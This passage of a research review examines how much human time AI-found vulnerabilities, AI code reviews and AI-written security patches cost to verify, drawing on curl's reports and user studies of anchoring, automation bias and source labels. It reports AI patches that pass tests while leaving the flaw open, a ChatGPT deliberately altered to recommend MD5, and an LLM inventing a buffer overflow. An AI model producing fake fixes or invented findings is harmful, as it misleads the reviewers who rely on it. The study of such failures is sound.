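A finding can therefore be technically correct and still cost more than it returns. Suppose that each of the 45 checks took 4 hours, that catching a low-severity vulnerability saves 20 hours and that catching an ordinary bug of this kind saves one. These hours are invented, but the counts are curl's:

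| curl's verdict | Findings | Hours spent checking | Hours saved | Net hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-severity vulnerability | 5 | 20 | 100 | +80 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 144 | 36 | −108 |
| No bug | 3 | 12 | 0 | −12 |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Total | 45 | 180 | 136 | −44 |

The correct but unimportant findings cause most of the loss. The four mistaken ones waste only 16 hours in total. With these savings, the batch saves more time than it takes only if each check takes less than about three hours. The result is sensitive to how much time an ordinary bug saves. If each one saved 3 hours, the team would save 28 hours overall.

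The table also leaves out the work that follows confirmation. For each vulnerability, the curl project has to find the first affected version, obtain a CVE identifier and write an advisory, and then distributors have to respond to it. Stenberg argues that this effort protects nobody when the problem has almost no chance of occurring in practice.

But a single serious finding can outweigh many poor batches. The upload flaw that curl rated high also came from OSS Scanner, before curl enrolled. Luna Tong, an Anthropic researcher, reported it on September 15, and curl's security team confirmed it within hours. Stenberg praised the report and its reproducer. A project that stopped checking the scanner's findings because most are trivial would risk missing another serious flaw.

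### Why a plausible report takes longer to judge

In an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) said that assessing reports takes "hours to days per issue" and that better reports take longer. Once the team has confirmed a problem, the fix is usually quick.

The talk also showed an older report that was entirely invented, including the crash and the function it blamed. A maintainer can reject such a report in minutes by searching the code for the function's name. When a report is technically correct, the search finds the function, and the maintainer has to go on to the harder questions about reachability, intended behaviour and severity.

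Suppose finding the code takes 5 minutes, tracing its callers an hour, reproducing the fault another hour, and judging its consequences two more. Checking the invented report takes 5 minutes, while checking a correct report of an unimportant bug takes just over 4 hours. In both cases, the maintainer concludes that there is no vulnerability.

Good writing also used to be a useful clue because it often reflected careful analysis, but inexperienced reporters can now produce text that follows all the conventions, according to *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026). The survey concludes that the bottleneck has moved from spotting obviously flawed reports to deciding whether a well-structured one describes a real vulnerability. By October 2026, Stenberg considered invented reports practically gone at curl and described the remaining problem as a high volume of high-quality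 reports.

The bug reports that Liu and colleagues studied partly support this account. When a person had encountered a bug and used AI to help report it, the report was usually more complete than others, yet maintainers took 0.46 more actions on it than on comparable reports. About half of the additional actions went into investigating and testing the claim. Maintainers also asked for more information, which the researchers attribute to having to separate what the person had seen from what the AI had guessed.

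Confirming the bug doesn't confirm everything else in the report. Maintainers rejected about a third of the technical claims and about a third of the proposed fixes even in reports they accepted as valid.

Reports of bugs that an AI had discovered by itself got much less attention, with 0.93 fewer maintainer actions per report. Of the 160 such reports that projects closed within 90 days, 96 had no clear verdict, and 71 of those had no comments. Maintainers seem to have dismissed these reports without checking them, as the cost model predicts when checking takes a lot of work. Liu and colleagues suggest other reasons, including that the reports had no affected user and no person who could answer questions. Their data come from public trackers, and maintainers may treat private security reports more carefully.

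### How long a check takes

Contrast Security, which sells tools that protect applications while they run, scanned a 1.8-million-line application with a simple setup built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The scan took 7 hours, cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Assuming 30 minutes per finding and $72 an hour for a security engineer, the company estimated that sorting them would cost about $128,000.

This is a vendor's estimate, and the labour figure depends entirely on its assumptions. Contrast Security did not time anyone working through the list, and it acknowledges that many of the findings aren't worth checking. If the engineer checked only the 1,000 findings the model rated high, the cost would fall to $36,000. If every check took 4 hours, as it might for some reports to curl, it would be just over $1 million. The company also recommends monitoring applications as they run, which its products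 do.

Johnson and colleagues directly measured how long people took to check findings. They gave 24 people findings that Semgrep, a conventional static analysis tool, had reported in a Java application written for security training. A language model explained each finding, and participants had to decide whether the finding was real and suggest a fix. The researchers used the session transcripts to time how long each participant took to state a first verdict.

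Participants took a median of 3.5 minutes per finding. The median fell from 5.1 minutes for the first finding in a session to 1.2 for the fourth, so participants spent much of the time getting used to the program and the task. At 3.5 minutes each, Contrast Security's 3,560 findings would cost about $15,000 to sort.

But the quick verdicts were not reliable. Participants were right 46% of the time with one version of the explanation tool and 53% with the other, counting "unsure" as wrong. Without the unsure answers, the figures are 56% and 63%. Half of the ten findings were false alarms, so random guessing would have been right about half the time. Many participants were also new to the work, and 14 of the 24 had never used a static analysis tool. The experiment shows how fast people form an opinion about a finding, but checking it can take much longer.

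The 10 to 20 minutes per alarm reported at Tencent is probably closer to the time a proper check takes, because professional developers judged the alarms and a second reviewer went over their work. However, Du and colleagues got the figure from interviews with developers, who may misremember. The alarms also involved three familiar types of error, such as dividing by zero, which are usually easier to judge than a flaw in how two network protocols interact.

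| Source | What people checked | Time per finding | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | Static analysis findings with AI explanations | 3.5 minutes (median) | Timed from transcripts |
| Du and colleagues | Static analysis alarms at Tencent | 10 to 20 minutes | Developer interviews |
| Contrast Security | Findings from an AI scan | 30 minutes | Assumption |
| Stenberg | Vulnerability reports to curl | Hours to days | Maintainer's experience |

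These times differ by a factor of a hundred or more, mostly because people were doing different jobs. Someone giving a first opinion on a warning in a small application can skip most of the questions that a curl maintainer has to answer. None of the four sources measured how long maintainers took to reach a correct verdict on AI-discovered flaws.

Elapsed time is a poor measure of the work it takes to check a finding. *TianoForge* (2026) reports that sorting 37 issues in a firmware project took an average of 10.86 days, but this appears to include the time the issues spent waiting for someone to look at them.

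The split between suspecting a flaw and checking it is easier to measure in AI agents. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) analysed 300 runs in which a small model, Qwen3.8-Flash, searched open-source projects for vulnerabilities. Checking a suspicion took 11.1 times as long as forming one, and the agents abandoned 63% of their checks before reaching a conclusion. The researchers counted ambiguous steps as checking, so the true ratio may be somewhat lower. Human reviewers may divide their time differently, but the result makes it unlikely that human slowness alone explains why checking takes so long.

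*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) recommends that anyone who publishes results from an AI bug finder include validation time, maintainer review time and the number of accepted fixes per maintainer-hour. Such figures are still rare. Even curl's account of its 45 findings, which is unusually open about the verdicts, doesn't give the hours spent reaching them.

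## How reviewers work when a model has reviewed the code first

A finding takes time to check, and it also affects how the reviewer treats the rest of the code. To judge that effect, we need to know how much reviewers find when they start without any findings.

### What reviewers find on their own

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most with at least three years of professional experience, to review a 160-line Java change online. The code registered new users for a web service, and the researchers had put two vulnerabilities in it. One wrote users' personal data to a log file whenever a database command failed. The other hashed passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break. All but one group were told to look for security problems, and two of those groups also got a checklist.

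| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logging flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist tailored to this code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The instruction alone raised the share of vulnerabilities that people found from 12% to 54%, or about four and a half times. The eightfold increase that Braz and colleagues describe is in the odds of finding a vulnerability, not in the share found.

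The checklists made no significant difference, even when every item applied to the code. Some people who had a checklist but missed the MD5 flaw said they hadn't known that MD5 was weak. A checklist can remind a reviewer to check how the passwords are protected, but the reviewer still has to know whether that method is weak.

Several people in the group without security instructions said they had focused on things like structure and readability. Three said finding the MD5 flaw wasn't their responsibility, and one of them assumed there would be a separate security assessment.

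These results suggest that a model's comments could help a lot, since even people who were looking for security problems missed nearly half of them. They also suggest that what people find depends heavily on where they focus, so a comment about one part of the code could make them miss something in another. The percentages are rough because the code had only two flaws and more than two-thirds of the people who opened the experiment didn't finish it.

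### Starting from a GPT-4 review

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when reviewers start with a model's comments. They analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers, who had an average of 11 years of programming experience. The reviews covered six small programs, including a stopwatch, a to-do list and a game of tic-tac-toe. Each program had a Java and a Python version, and the versions ranged from 75 to 528 lines of code.

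The researchers had put 48 issues into the 12 versions. These included duplicated code, documentation that didn't match what the program did, and a hexadecimal converter that used base 8 instead of base 16.

They compared three conditions, with 24 reviews in each:

- **Manual:** the reviewer started with no comments.
- **GPT-4:** the reviewer started with a review that GPT-4 had written.
- **Complete:** the reviewer started with comments on every injected issue. The researchers had written these themselves and used ChatGPT to rephrase them, but they told reviewers that the comments came from an automated tool.

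Reviewers could delete or reword the comments they received and add their own. Software in the code editor recorded what they did.

| | Manual | GPT-4 | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the supplied comments (mean) | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that the reviewer kept (mean) | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Share of injected issues in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
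| Different lines that the reviewers commented on between them | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes per review (mean / median) | 42 / 37 | 56 / 42 | 57 / 50 |
| Reviewer's confidence, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Reviewers kept 89% of GPT-4's issues on average. (This is higher than 7.1 out of 8.8, or 81%, presumably because it averages the percentages from individual reviews.) Their final reviews contained more issues than the manual reviews, but no more of the injected issues. GPT-4's comments covered 42% of the injected issues on average, so reviewers added few of those it had missed.

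Most of the additional issues were minor. Two developers from outside the experiment rated severity from 1 to 3, and their ratings averaged 2.2 for the injected issues, 1.8 for the other issues people found, and 1.6 for the other issues GPT-4 found. For example, GPT-4 suggested adding explanatory comments to code that was already fairly clear, but it missed the base 8 bug. The two raters agreed only loosely, so small differences between these averages don't mean much.

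GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a current model would probably have found far more of the injected issues. The experiment also provides little evidence about security, because most of the injected issues made the code harder to maintain, and only 22% of the Java issues and 36% of the Python issues were functional defects. The programs were small enough to read in one sitting. The researchers warn that 24 reviews per condition may be too few to detect real differences.

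### Why complete comments saved no time

The complete condition matters most for judging newer models because its result doesn't depend on GPT-4's mistakes. Reviewers received about four comments, all correct, which covered every issue the researchers had planted. They still took 57 minutes on average, compared with 42 for a manual review. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so we can't conclude that the comments slowed reviewers down, but there is no sign that they saved time.

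Reviewers in the complete condition spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 in the manual condition. They had to understand each comment, find the code it referred to and decide whether it was right. This work is the checking cost in the cost model. Greater precision reduces the number of wasted checks but doesn't make each check shorter. Reviewers could have saved time by trusting the comments and looking no further, but they couldn't know whether the comments were correct and complete.

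A better model may therefore improve reviews without making them faster. Reviews in the complete condition included about twice as many of the injected issues as those in the manual condition, but took roughly a third longer. The extra time is well worth it if the issues are serious vulnerabilities. Reviewers who had used an accurate tool for months might start to skip the checks, which would save time but make them more likely to miss the tool's mistakes. Tufano and colleagues say that longer studies are needed to find out whether this happens.

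No one seems to have directly replicated this experiment with a stronger model. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (October 2026) still relied on it to describe how AI reviews affect expert reviewers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (October 2026) called for controlled studies of how AI-written pull requests affect reviewers, including their fatigue and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily).

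Evidence from companies is mixed on whether AI review saves time. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* describes a study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many automated comments, but pull requests took longer to close. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) cites an experiment with more than 200 engineers in which an AI assistant cut the average duration of a review by 23%. Such durations can include time when nobody is working on the review, and a shorter review is an improvement only if people still catch the flaws. *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (Ramesh, Bose and colleagues, 2025) reports that four of the nine developers who tried an AI reviewer at the telecoms company for fifteen days said it saved them time, though the tool used small open models that are now old.

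Two randomised trials at Meta support the idea that people spend time checking whatever a tool shows them. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a system that turns a reviewer's comment into a proposed patch for the code's author. When reviewers could also see the patches, they spent 5.5% longer looking at each change. Meta then collapsed the patches in the reviewer's view, and the increase disappeared. The researchers concluded that reviewers had felt responsible for checking the patches.

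Reviewers can spend more time on code without reading it more thoroughly. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all of the code, but some passages were labelled as AI-written. Each of these passages carried the label for only some participants.

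Participants' eyes rested longer on the labelled passages. The label added about 5 seconds (33%) on a six-line passage and 15 seconds (60%) on a more complex one of 25 lines, but made little difference on very short passages. The jumps between resting points stayed the same length, which the researchers interpret as a sign that participants did not read the labelled code more thoroughly, although many said they had.

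Jump length is an indirect measure of thoroughness, and Khojah and colleagues didn't measure how many faults people found. Their labels were also about who had written the code, so we can't infer from the experiment how people treat an AI's findings. But participants' eye movements didn't match what they said, which is a reason to be careful with surveys about AI review, including the one at Ericsson.

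### Anchoring on the model's comments

People often conflate three errors when they discuss over-reliance on AI reviewers. Suppose the model's report of an overflow at line 212 of the address-book library is false, and the library has a real flaw elsewhere. The reviewer might accept the false report, and might also concentrate on line 212 and fail to search the rest of the code. If the model had reported nothing, the reviewer might have trusted the clean result and approved the code.

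Preventing one of these errors can make another more likely. A reviewer who spends an hour checking line 212 probably won't accept the false alarm, but has an hour less to search for the real flaw.

Tufano and colleagues measured anchoring, the tendency to focus on what was suggested first at the expense of the rest of the code. Reviewers who started with GPT-4's comments commented on 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 for manual reviewers. Individual reviews covered about as many lines in each condition, so the total was lower because different reviewers commented on the same places more often. In three manual reviews of the Java number converter, reviewers raised eight issues at places that only one of them mentioned. In three reviews that started from GPT-4's comments, they raised only three such issues. A team that assigns two reviewers so that they notice different things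 may therefore gain less from the second if both start from the model's comments.

Reviewers who were given a list of issues still searched for others. Subtracting the listed issues they kept from the total in their final reviews leaves 4.7 issues of their own in the GPT-4 condition and 5.6 in the complete condition, compared with 7.7 in the manual condition. Anchoring may not explain all of this drop, since a reviewer can't add an issue that is already on the list.

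The injected issues give a better test. GPT-4's comments covered 42% of them, and manual reviewers found about half. If reviewers given those comments had also found about half of the remaining 58%, their total would have been roughly 71%. Their actual total was 50%. This comparison assumes that the issues GPT-4 missed were no harder for people to find than the others. If they were harder, anchoring explains less of the gap.

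An earlier experiment found no such effect from a human reviewer's comment. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) had 85 developers review a code change and showed some of them an existing comment about one bug. Those who saw the comment found bugs of other types about as often as those who didn't, though the researchers had expected them to find fewer. When the comment concerned a missing check for empty values, which reviewers rarely look for, they were more likely to find another bug of that type, as the researchers had expected.

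The two experiments may have had conflicting results because nine comments from a model can look like a finished review, while a single comment from a colleague clearly leaves most of the review to do. But the experiments also used different code and different types of issue.

*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) compared comments given up front with help on demand. Ten developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar each reviewed two of the company's pull requests with an assistant built on OpenAI's o4-mini. For one pull request, the assistant began with a summary and a list of possible problems, and for the other it only answered questions. The researchers designed the on-demand version partly to avoid the anchoring that Tufano and colleagues had reported.

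The developers generally preferred to get the review up front, especially for large changes and unfamiliar code. Some said they would prefer help on demand for code they knew well. One developer worried about focusing on the AI's suggestions, saying "maybe I could miss something else", and proposed looking for issues first and then asking the assistant whether there were any more. Tufano and colleagues also recommend this order. They expect it to catch more issues but not to save time, though neither group tested it.

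The WirelessCar experiment collected opinions and observations but did not count the flaws people found, so it measured none of the three errors. It does suggest a practical difficulty, because people preferred the version that is more likely to anchor them.

### Accepting wrong comments

The 89% in Tufano and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish that people accept whatever a model tells them, because the researchers didn't plant false comments or report how many of GPT-4's comments were wrong. If nearly all of GPT-4's comments were correct, reviewers were right to keep them. In the complete condition, all the supplied comments were correct, so reviewers had good reason to keep every one.

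To measure how often reviewers accept wrong suggestions, researchers need suggestions they know to be wrong. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) used such suggestions with 385 participants. They accepted wrong code revisions more often when the code was complex, whether the revisions were labeled as coming from an AI or a person.

People seem to be more selective about AI comments in their everyday work. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that 60% of valid human comments in open-source projects led to code changes, compared with between 0.9% and 19.2% of valid AI comments, depending on the tool. This doesn't contradict the 89%, because keeping a comment in an experimental review takes no effort, while acting on one means changing the code. But the 89% is a poor guide to how often AI comments affect software. The low figures also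 don't show that developers were good at spotting errors, because the researchers considered these comments valid.

Developers were much harder to convince when they reviewed alerts about their own code. In *Closing the Gap*, Steenhoek, Sivaraman and colleagues (2024) built a vulnerability detector for a popular code editor and had 17 Microsoft developers run it on projects they worked on or knew well. A small model marked suspicious code, then GPT-4 filtered out the alerts it classified as false and explained the rest. The developers scanned 24 projects with more than 1.7 million lines of code and got 170 alerts.

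On a benchmark of known vulnerabilities, the tool had a precision of 80% and a recall of 32%. In the study, developers gave feedback on 51 of the filtered alerts and considered only 18% of them useful and free of significant problems. Another 51% were false alarms because the tool lacked context, and 31% flagged a harmless pattern as dangerous. For example, the tool warned that an attacker could redirect users to a malicious website, but the developer knew that the address came from a database that outsiders couldn't change.

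The benchmark was a poor guide partly because it used Python code, while most of the developers worked in C# or TypeScript. Each example also fit inside a single function, so the tool rarely had to trace where a value came from. Both models are now old, and a current agent could look up that database itself.

It is hard to say how much of the difference between 89% and 18% comes from the reviewers. The developers at Microsoft knew their own code, while the people in Tufano and colleagues' experiment were reading unfamiliar programs. But the alerts were also worse, and an alert about a vulnerability is a stronger claim than a suggestion about style. Steenhoek and colleagues relied on the developers to decide which alerts were right, so they could measure how often developers rejected alerts but not how often they accepted wrong ones. Of the developers, 53% said they trusted the tool's warnings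 and 59% said they would keep using it.

### Trusting a clean result

None of these studies measured what people do when a model reports nothing. Tufano and colleagues came closest, by accident, when GPT-4 reported no issues in the Python stopwatch, although they had put four in it. They don't give separate results for the people who received this empty review, and there can only have been a few.

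Developers in the Microsoft study scanned about 6,900 files and got 170 alerts, which means almost all of the files came back clean. The tool had missed two-thirds of the known vulnerabilities in the benchmark, so some of the clean files may well have contained flaws. Nobody searched them, and the researchers didn't ask whether a clean scan made the developers less careful.

Many developers know that AI reviewers miss things. In a survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 54% said that AI comments failed to catch all the important issues at least half the time, the most frequent problem with AI review in the survey. 28% said that the feedback was difficult or time-consuming to verify that often. But people who know that a tool misses flaws may still approve code too quickly when it finds nothing, a risk that OpenAI has also warned about. One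 of Braz and colleagues' participants missed a vulnerability after assuming that somebody else would check for security problems, and that assumption is easier to make when an AI has reviewed the code.

A direct test would give one group of reviewers flawed code with an AI review that reports no problems, give another group the same code without an AI review, and compare how many flaws each group finds. The result would matter in practice because GitHub's AI reviewer often makes no comments.

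## Wrong fixes, and who notices them

Many AI findings come with a proposed patch. After confirming the finding, a reviewer still has to decide whether the patch works, which is usually harder. A reviewer can confirm a finding with one input that triggers the flaw, but confirming a patch would require knowing that no input still triggers it and that the rest of the program still works as it should. One counterexample is enough to show that a patch is wrong, but someone has to think of that counterexample to test it.

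### Passing the tests with the hole still open

The model's fix for line 212 of the address-book library rejects names longer than 64 bytes. Suppose the function also writes a zero byte after each name, as C programs usually do to mark the end of text. A name of exactly 64 bytes passes the new check, and the zero byte lands just outside the block. The reproducer with the 200-byte name no longer crashes the program, and neither does any other test with a name over 64 bytes. The reviewer finds the remaining overflow only by testing a name of exactly 64 bytes.

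*P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes a real fix with a similar gap. The Java library plexus-utils unpacks archives, and a file name starting with `../` could make it write outside the folder the user had chosen. In 2016 its developers added a check that the file's full path begins with the folder's path, which stopped the reported attack. But the check only compared characters, so if the user had chosen `/tmp/x/target`, it also allowed files in `/tmp/x/target_EVIL`, a different folder next to it. The developers closed this gap more than nine years later by requiring a path separator after the folder's name.

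AI-written patches often have the same problem. Iranmanesh and colleagues had one AI agent patch 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java projects while another attacked the patched programs. In 41% of runs, the attacker found a new way to exploit the same vulnerability after the patch had blocked the original exploit. A failed attack doesn't prove the patch correct, because the attacker's search is limited.

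A patch can also block too much. Rejecting every name over 32 bytes would stop the overflow but also lock out contacts with long names. *ContraFix* (2026), a paper about an AI repair system, reports 77 patches that passed a benchmark's checks but were incorrect. Of these, 44 were incomplete or stopped only the known exploit, and 33 broke legitimate behaviour. *CodeMechanic* (2026) examines 51 of its system's patches by hand, all of which had stopped the known exploit. Seventeen did the same as the developers' own repair, 17 fixed the reported problem but left related ones open, and 17 broke something the program was supposed to do.

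Careful reading doesn't always show whether a patch is correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an audit of 877 AI patches for ordinary bugs, all of which had passed a benchmark's tests. Additional tests found suspicious differences in behaviour between 260 of them and the developers' fixes. When people inspected 77 of these, they judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51, sometimes because it was unclear what the program should have done with the input. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes expert review of security patches as usually reliable, but too labour-intensive for the number of vulnerabilities waiting for a fix.

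Faulty patches make it less attractive to act on a finding without checking. In the cost model, accepting a finding unchecked was worth pS − (1 − p)L, which assumes that the fix works whenever the finding is true. If the fix works only with probability q, the value is:

pqS − (1 − p)L

If every fix works, accepting a finding with a 60% chance of being true, an S of 5 hours and an L of 3 hours is worth 1.8 hours. If only two-thirds of fixes work, which was the share of acceptable patches in the CodeMechanic audit, that value falls to 0.8 hours. The real loss is probably larger, because a bad patch can break something else and people stop looking for a flaw they think they have fixed.

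### Can reviewers recognise a wrong patch?

*On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches* (Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci, 2024) studied this question with 72 master's students in computer science in Amsterdam. The students reviewed seven real vulnerabilities in open-source Java projects, with four or five candidate patches for each. The patches came from seven automated repair tools that predate the use of large language models for repair.

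Every patch had passed the available tests, including one for the vulnerability itself. Three experts had sorted the patches by hand into correct, partially correct (fixes the vulnerability but may break something else) and wrong. The students sorted each patch into the same categories, then chose one to adopt for each vulnerability.

Papotti and colleagues report that students recognised 43% of the wrong patches as wrong and 24% of the correct ones as correct. They conclude that wrong patches are easier to identify, and that code review can filter them out. The 43% is hard to reconcile with the paper's own counts for each patch, which put the figure at about 67%:

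| Experts' verdict | Patches | Students said wrong | Students said partially correct | Students said correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 17 | 67% | 23% | 10% |
| Partially correct | 10 | 75% | 18% | 7% |
| Correct | 7 | 56% | 22% | 22% |

The conclusion is weaker than it sounds with either figure, because the students called most patches wrong, including more than half of the correct ones. Someone who rejected every patch would catch all the wrong ones without being able to tell good patches from bad.

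The students had some ability to tell correct patches from wrong ones. They were about twice as likely to call a patch correct when it was correct as when it was wrong. For the four vulnerabilities with at least one correct patch available, they adopted a correct one 51% of the time, where random choice would have given 36%. For the other three, every patch was at least partly faulty and the students had to adopt one anyway, whereas a reviewer at work could have rejected them all.

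The students' comments show why the task was hard. In one case, where a program could get stuck in an endless loop, some students rejected correct patches because they didn't like deleting code. Others saw that the deleted code did nothing useful. Rerunning the tests would not have helped the students, since every patch had already passed.

Most of the students (58%) had no experience finding vulnerabilities, and professionals might do better. But the tools were crude by current standards. Today's models explain their patches and usually write tidier code, so their mistakes may be harder to spot.

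### Fixing a flaw with a model's help

People also write fixes with a model, and they can correct its mistakes or adopt them. In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) plan an experiment on "fake fixes", patches that pass the visible functional tests but leave the vulnerability open. They expect people using an LLM to work faster but produce more fake fixes.

The researchers intend to recruit 60 freelance developers. After two practice tasks, each developer will repair four vulnerable Python programs, two with an LLM and two without, with at most 30 minutes for each program. The developers can run the visible tests as often as they like. A submitted patch must also pass hidden "Ghost Tests", which attack the same flaw in different ways. For the address-book library, the visible test might use a 200-byte name and the Ghost Test a 64-byte one. The researchers write the Ghost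 Tests by hand, so a patch that passes them could still be open to an attack the researchers didn't think of.

The main experiment has no results yet. Biolo and colleagues have published only a pilot, in which eight PhD students had 20 minutes per program and used GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model:

| Pilot results | With the LLM | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 16 | 16 |
| Passed all functional and security tests | 8 | 7 |
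| Fake fixes | 0 | 2 |
| Ran out of time | 7 | 5 |
| Mean time (minutes) | 13.8 | 15.6 |

The fake fixes go against the researchers' hypothesis, but two cases are far too few to count as evidence. If the LLM made no difference, both would still fall in the same group about half the time. The participants' own accounts are more informative. They said they didn't understand the vulnerabilities or the database systems well, and they trusted the assistant's output with little verification. Some had also noticed that changing a single line could make the visible tests pass.

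Biolo and colleagues summarise several earlier experiments on writing code with AI, and the results conflict. In a study by Perry and colleagues, 47 people wrote less secure code with an AI assistant on four of five tasks, but rated it as more secure. Sandoval and colleagues found only marginal differences among 58 people on one task in C. Asare and colleagues found that Copilot improved security on the harder of two problems.

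Serafini and colleagues came closest to testing a planted wrong fix. They altered ChatGPT to recommend MD5 to 76 participants, the same weak hashing method that many of Braz and colleagues' reviewers had failed to question. Warnings did not overcome the participants' reliance on the advice, and a warning is of limited use to someone who cannot tell which part of the answer is bad.

### The name on the patch

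When a patch is hard to judge, people may go by its source instead. Papotti and colleagues tested this in the second half of their experiment. After the students had chosen their patches, the researchers told one group, truthfully, that SeqTrans specialised in security, and told the other, falsely, that an ordinary repair tool did. Both groups could then change their choices.

In both groups, students adopted more of the named tool's patches than before, whether or not the patches were correct. Students who had been told the truth switched from one wrong patch to another 36 times, and from a correct patch to a wrong one 17 times. SeqTrans did specialise in security, but it had produced a correct patch for only one of the seven vulnerabilities.

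Papotti and colleagues attribute the switches to authority bias, the tendency to defer to an apparent expert. The experiment had no group that could reconsider without hearing anything new, so some switches may have been second thoughts. But second thoughts alone wouldn't explain why students moved towards whichever tool the researchers had named. Students may also have assumed that the researchers mentioned the tool for a reason.

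An AI label can have the opposite effect. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 111 master's students and 14 professionals from three companies. The analysis covered 93 valid responses, 79 of them from students. Each participant looked at four real Java vulnerabilities, including an unpacking flaw like the one in plexus-utils, where one folder's name begins with another's.

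For each vulnerability, participants chose between two patches. The researchers then told them that a human had written one and an LLM the other, and let them choose again. In fact, GPT-4o had written one patch in each pair and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the other. The researchers sometimes credited the human with the patch the participant had chosen and sometimes with the rejected one.

| | Switched after hearing an LLM wrote their choice | Switched after hearing a human wrote it |
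|---|---|---|
| Students | 30 of 158 (19.0%) | 10 of 158 (6.3%) |
| Professionals | 2 of 28 (7.1%) | 2 of 28 (7.1%) |
| Everyone | 32 of 186 (17.2%) | 12 of 186 (6.5%) |

The students showed a clear difference. The professionals showed none, but there were only 14 of them and they made four switches in total, which is too few to rule out a moderate bias.

Most people kept their choice even when they thought an LLM had written it. Participants didn't mention the source in 73% of the explanations they gave after the reveal. They still switched in 9% of those cases, perhaps because the source influenced them without their saying so, or because they had looked at the code again.

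All eight patches had passed their tests, and the researchers had reviewed them by hand and judged them correct. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the label, not whether people can spot a wrong fix. One participant rejected a patch because they thought an attacker could probably get around its file path filter, which is the right kind of suspicion even if the patch was sound.

The reasons people gave for their original choices are more worrying. Of the participants, 86% said readability had influenced them, and 82% said comments in the code had. Readable code is easier to verify, but the 2016 fix to plexus-utils, a simple and readable check, was wrong. The professionals mentioned security in only 27% of their reasons, compared with 49% for the students. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals assumed the patches were correct because they knew the patches had passed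 the tests. That assumption did no harm here, but it would have in Papotti and colleagues' experiment, where half of the patches that passed the tests were wrong.

The two experiments used different patches and different labels, so their results don't conflict. A specialist's name made students more willing to adopt a patch, and an AI label made them more willing to abandon one. In both cases the code was the same before and after the researchers named the source. A tool's record on similar flaws would be a good reason to raise or lower the estimate of p, but the participants didn't get one.

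### Expertise as a cheaper check

Expertise lowers V in the cost model, because an expert can often settle in minutes something that would take a novice hours. Suppose a finding has a 60% chance of being true, its fix works, and S and L are the same as before. An expert who needs half an hour to check the finding should check it, and gains 2.5 hours on average. A novice who needs 4 hours does best to accept it unchecked, and gains 1.8 hours on average.

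If a better AI raises the chance that a finding is correct to 95%, both the novice and the expert should accept it unchecked, for a gain of 4.6 hours each. The improvement saves the novice 2.8 hours but the expert only 2.1, because the expert was already catching the false findings. So the model predicts that people who find checking hardest benefit most when an AI becomes more accurate, and also lose most when they trust it too much.

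*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how much each group gains. It studied 24 novices and 24 experts in reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Each participant analysed two specially written programs, a server and an encrypted file manager, and explained how to get at a secret file. Participants could read the code but not run it, and they had an LLM for one of the two programs, chosen at random.

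The researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 8 and divided the score by the time taken. Participants classified themselves as novices or experts, but their scores support the classification. Without the LLM, experts averaged 4.79 points and novices 3.12.

With the LLM, novices' points per minute roughly doubled, from 0.04 to 0.07 after rounding. Their rate was then not significantly different from the experts', but the groups were too small to show that the two were equal. The experts' rate rose slightly, but not significantly.

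The scoring may have favoured what LLMs do well. Participants got a point for each standard algorithm they identified, and these points made up three of the eight for the server and two for the file manager. When the LLMs renamed functions containing standard algorithms, they chose a fitting name 85% of the time, compared with 66% for people. Some of the novices' gain may therefore have come from naming algorithms that experts would have recognised anyway.

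The gain also didn't reach everyone. Five of the ten participants who scored the most points per minute with the LLM were novices, but so were nine of the ten who scored the fewest. The weakest ten asked the LLM an average of 3.4 questions about each function, compared with 1.7 for the strongest ten. The weakest ten may have relied on it too much, or kept asking because they were stuck.

Experts using the LLM were more than twice as fast as those without it on four functions with standard algorithms, but took more than three times as long on two functions with custom logic.

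### Invented vulnerabilities

The clearest harm came from reports of flaws that didn't exist. Three participants asked the LLM to look for vulnerabilities in the server and then described a buffer overflow that it had made up. The LLM put the overflow in a different function for each participant, and each spent more than three times the average time on that function. They couldn't run the program, so they had to judge the claim only by reading the code.

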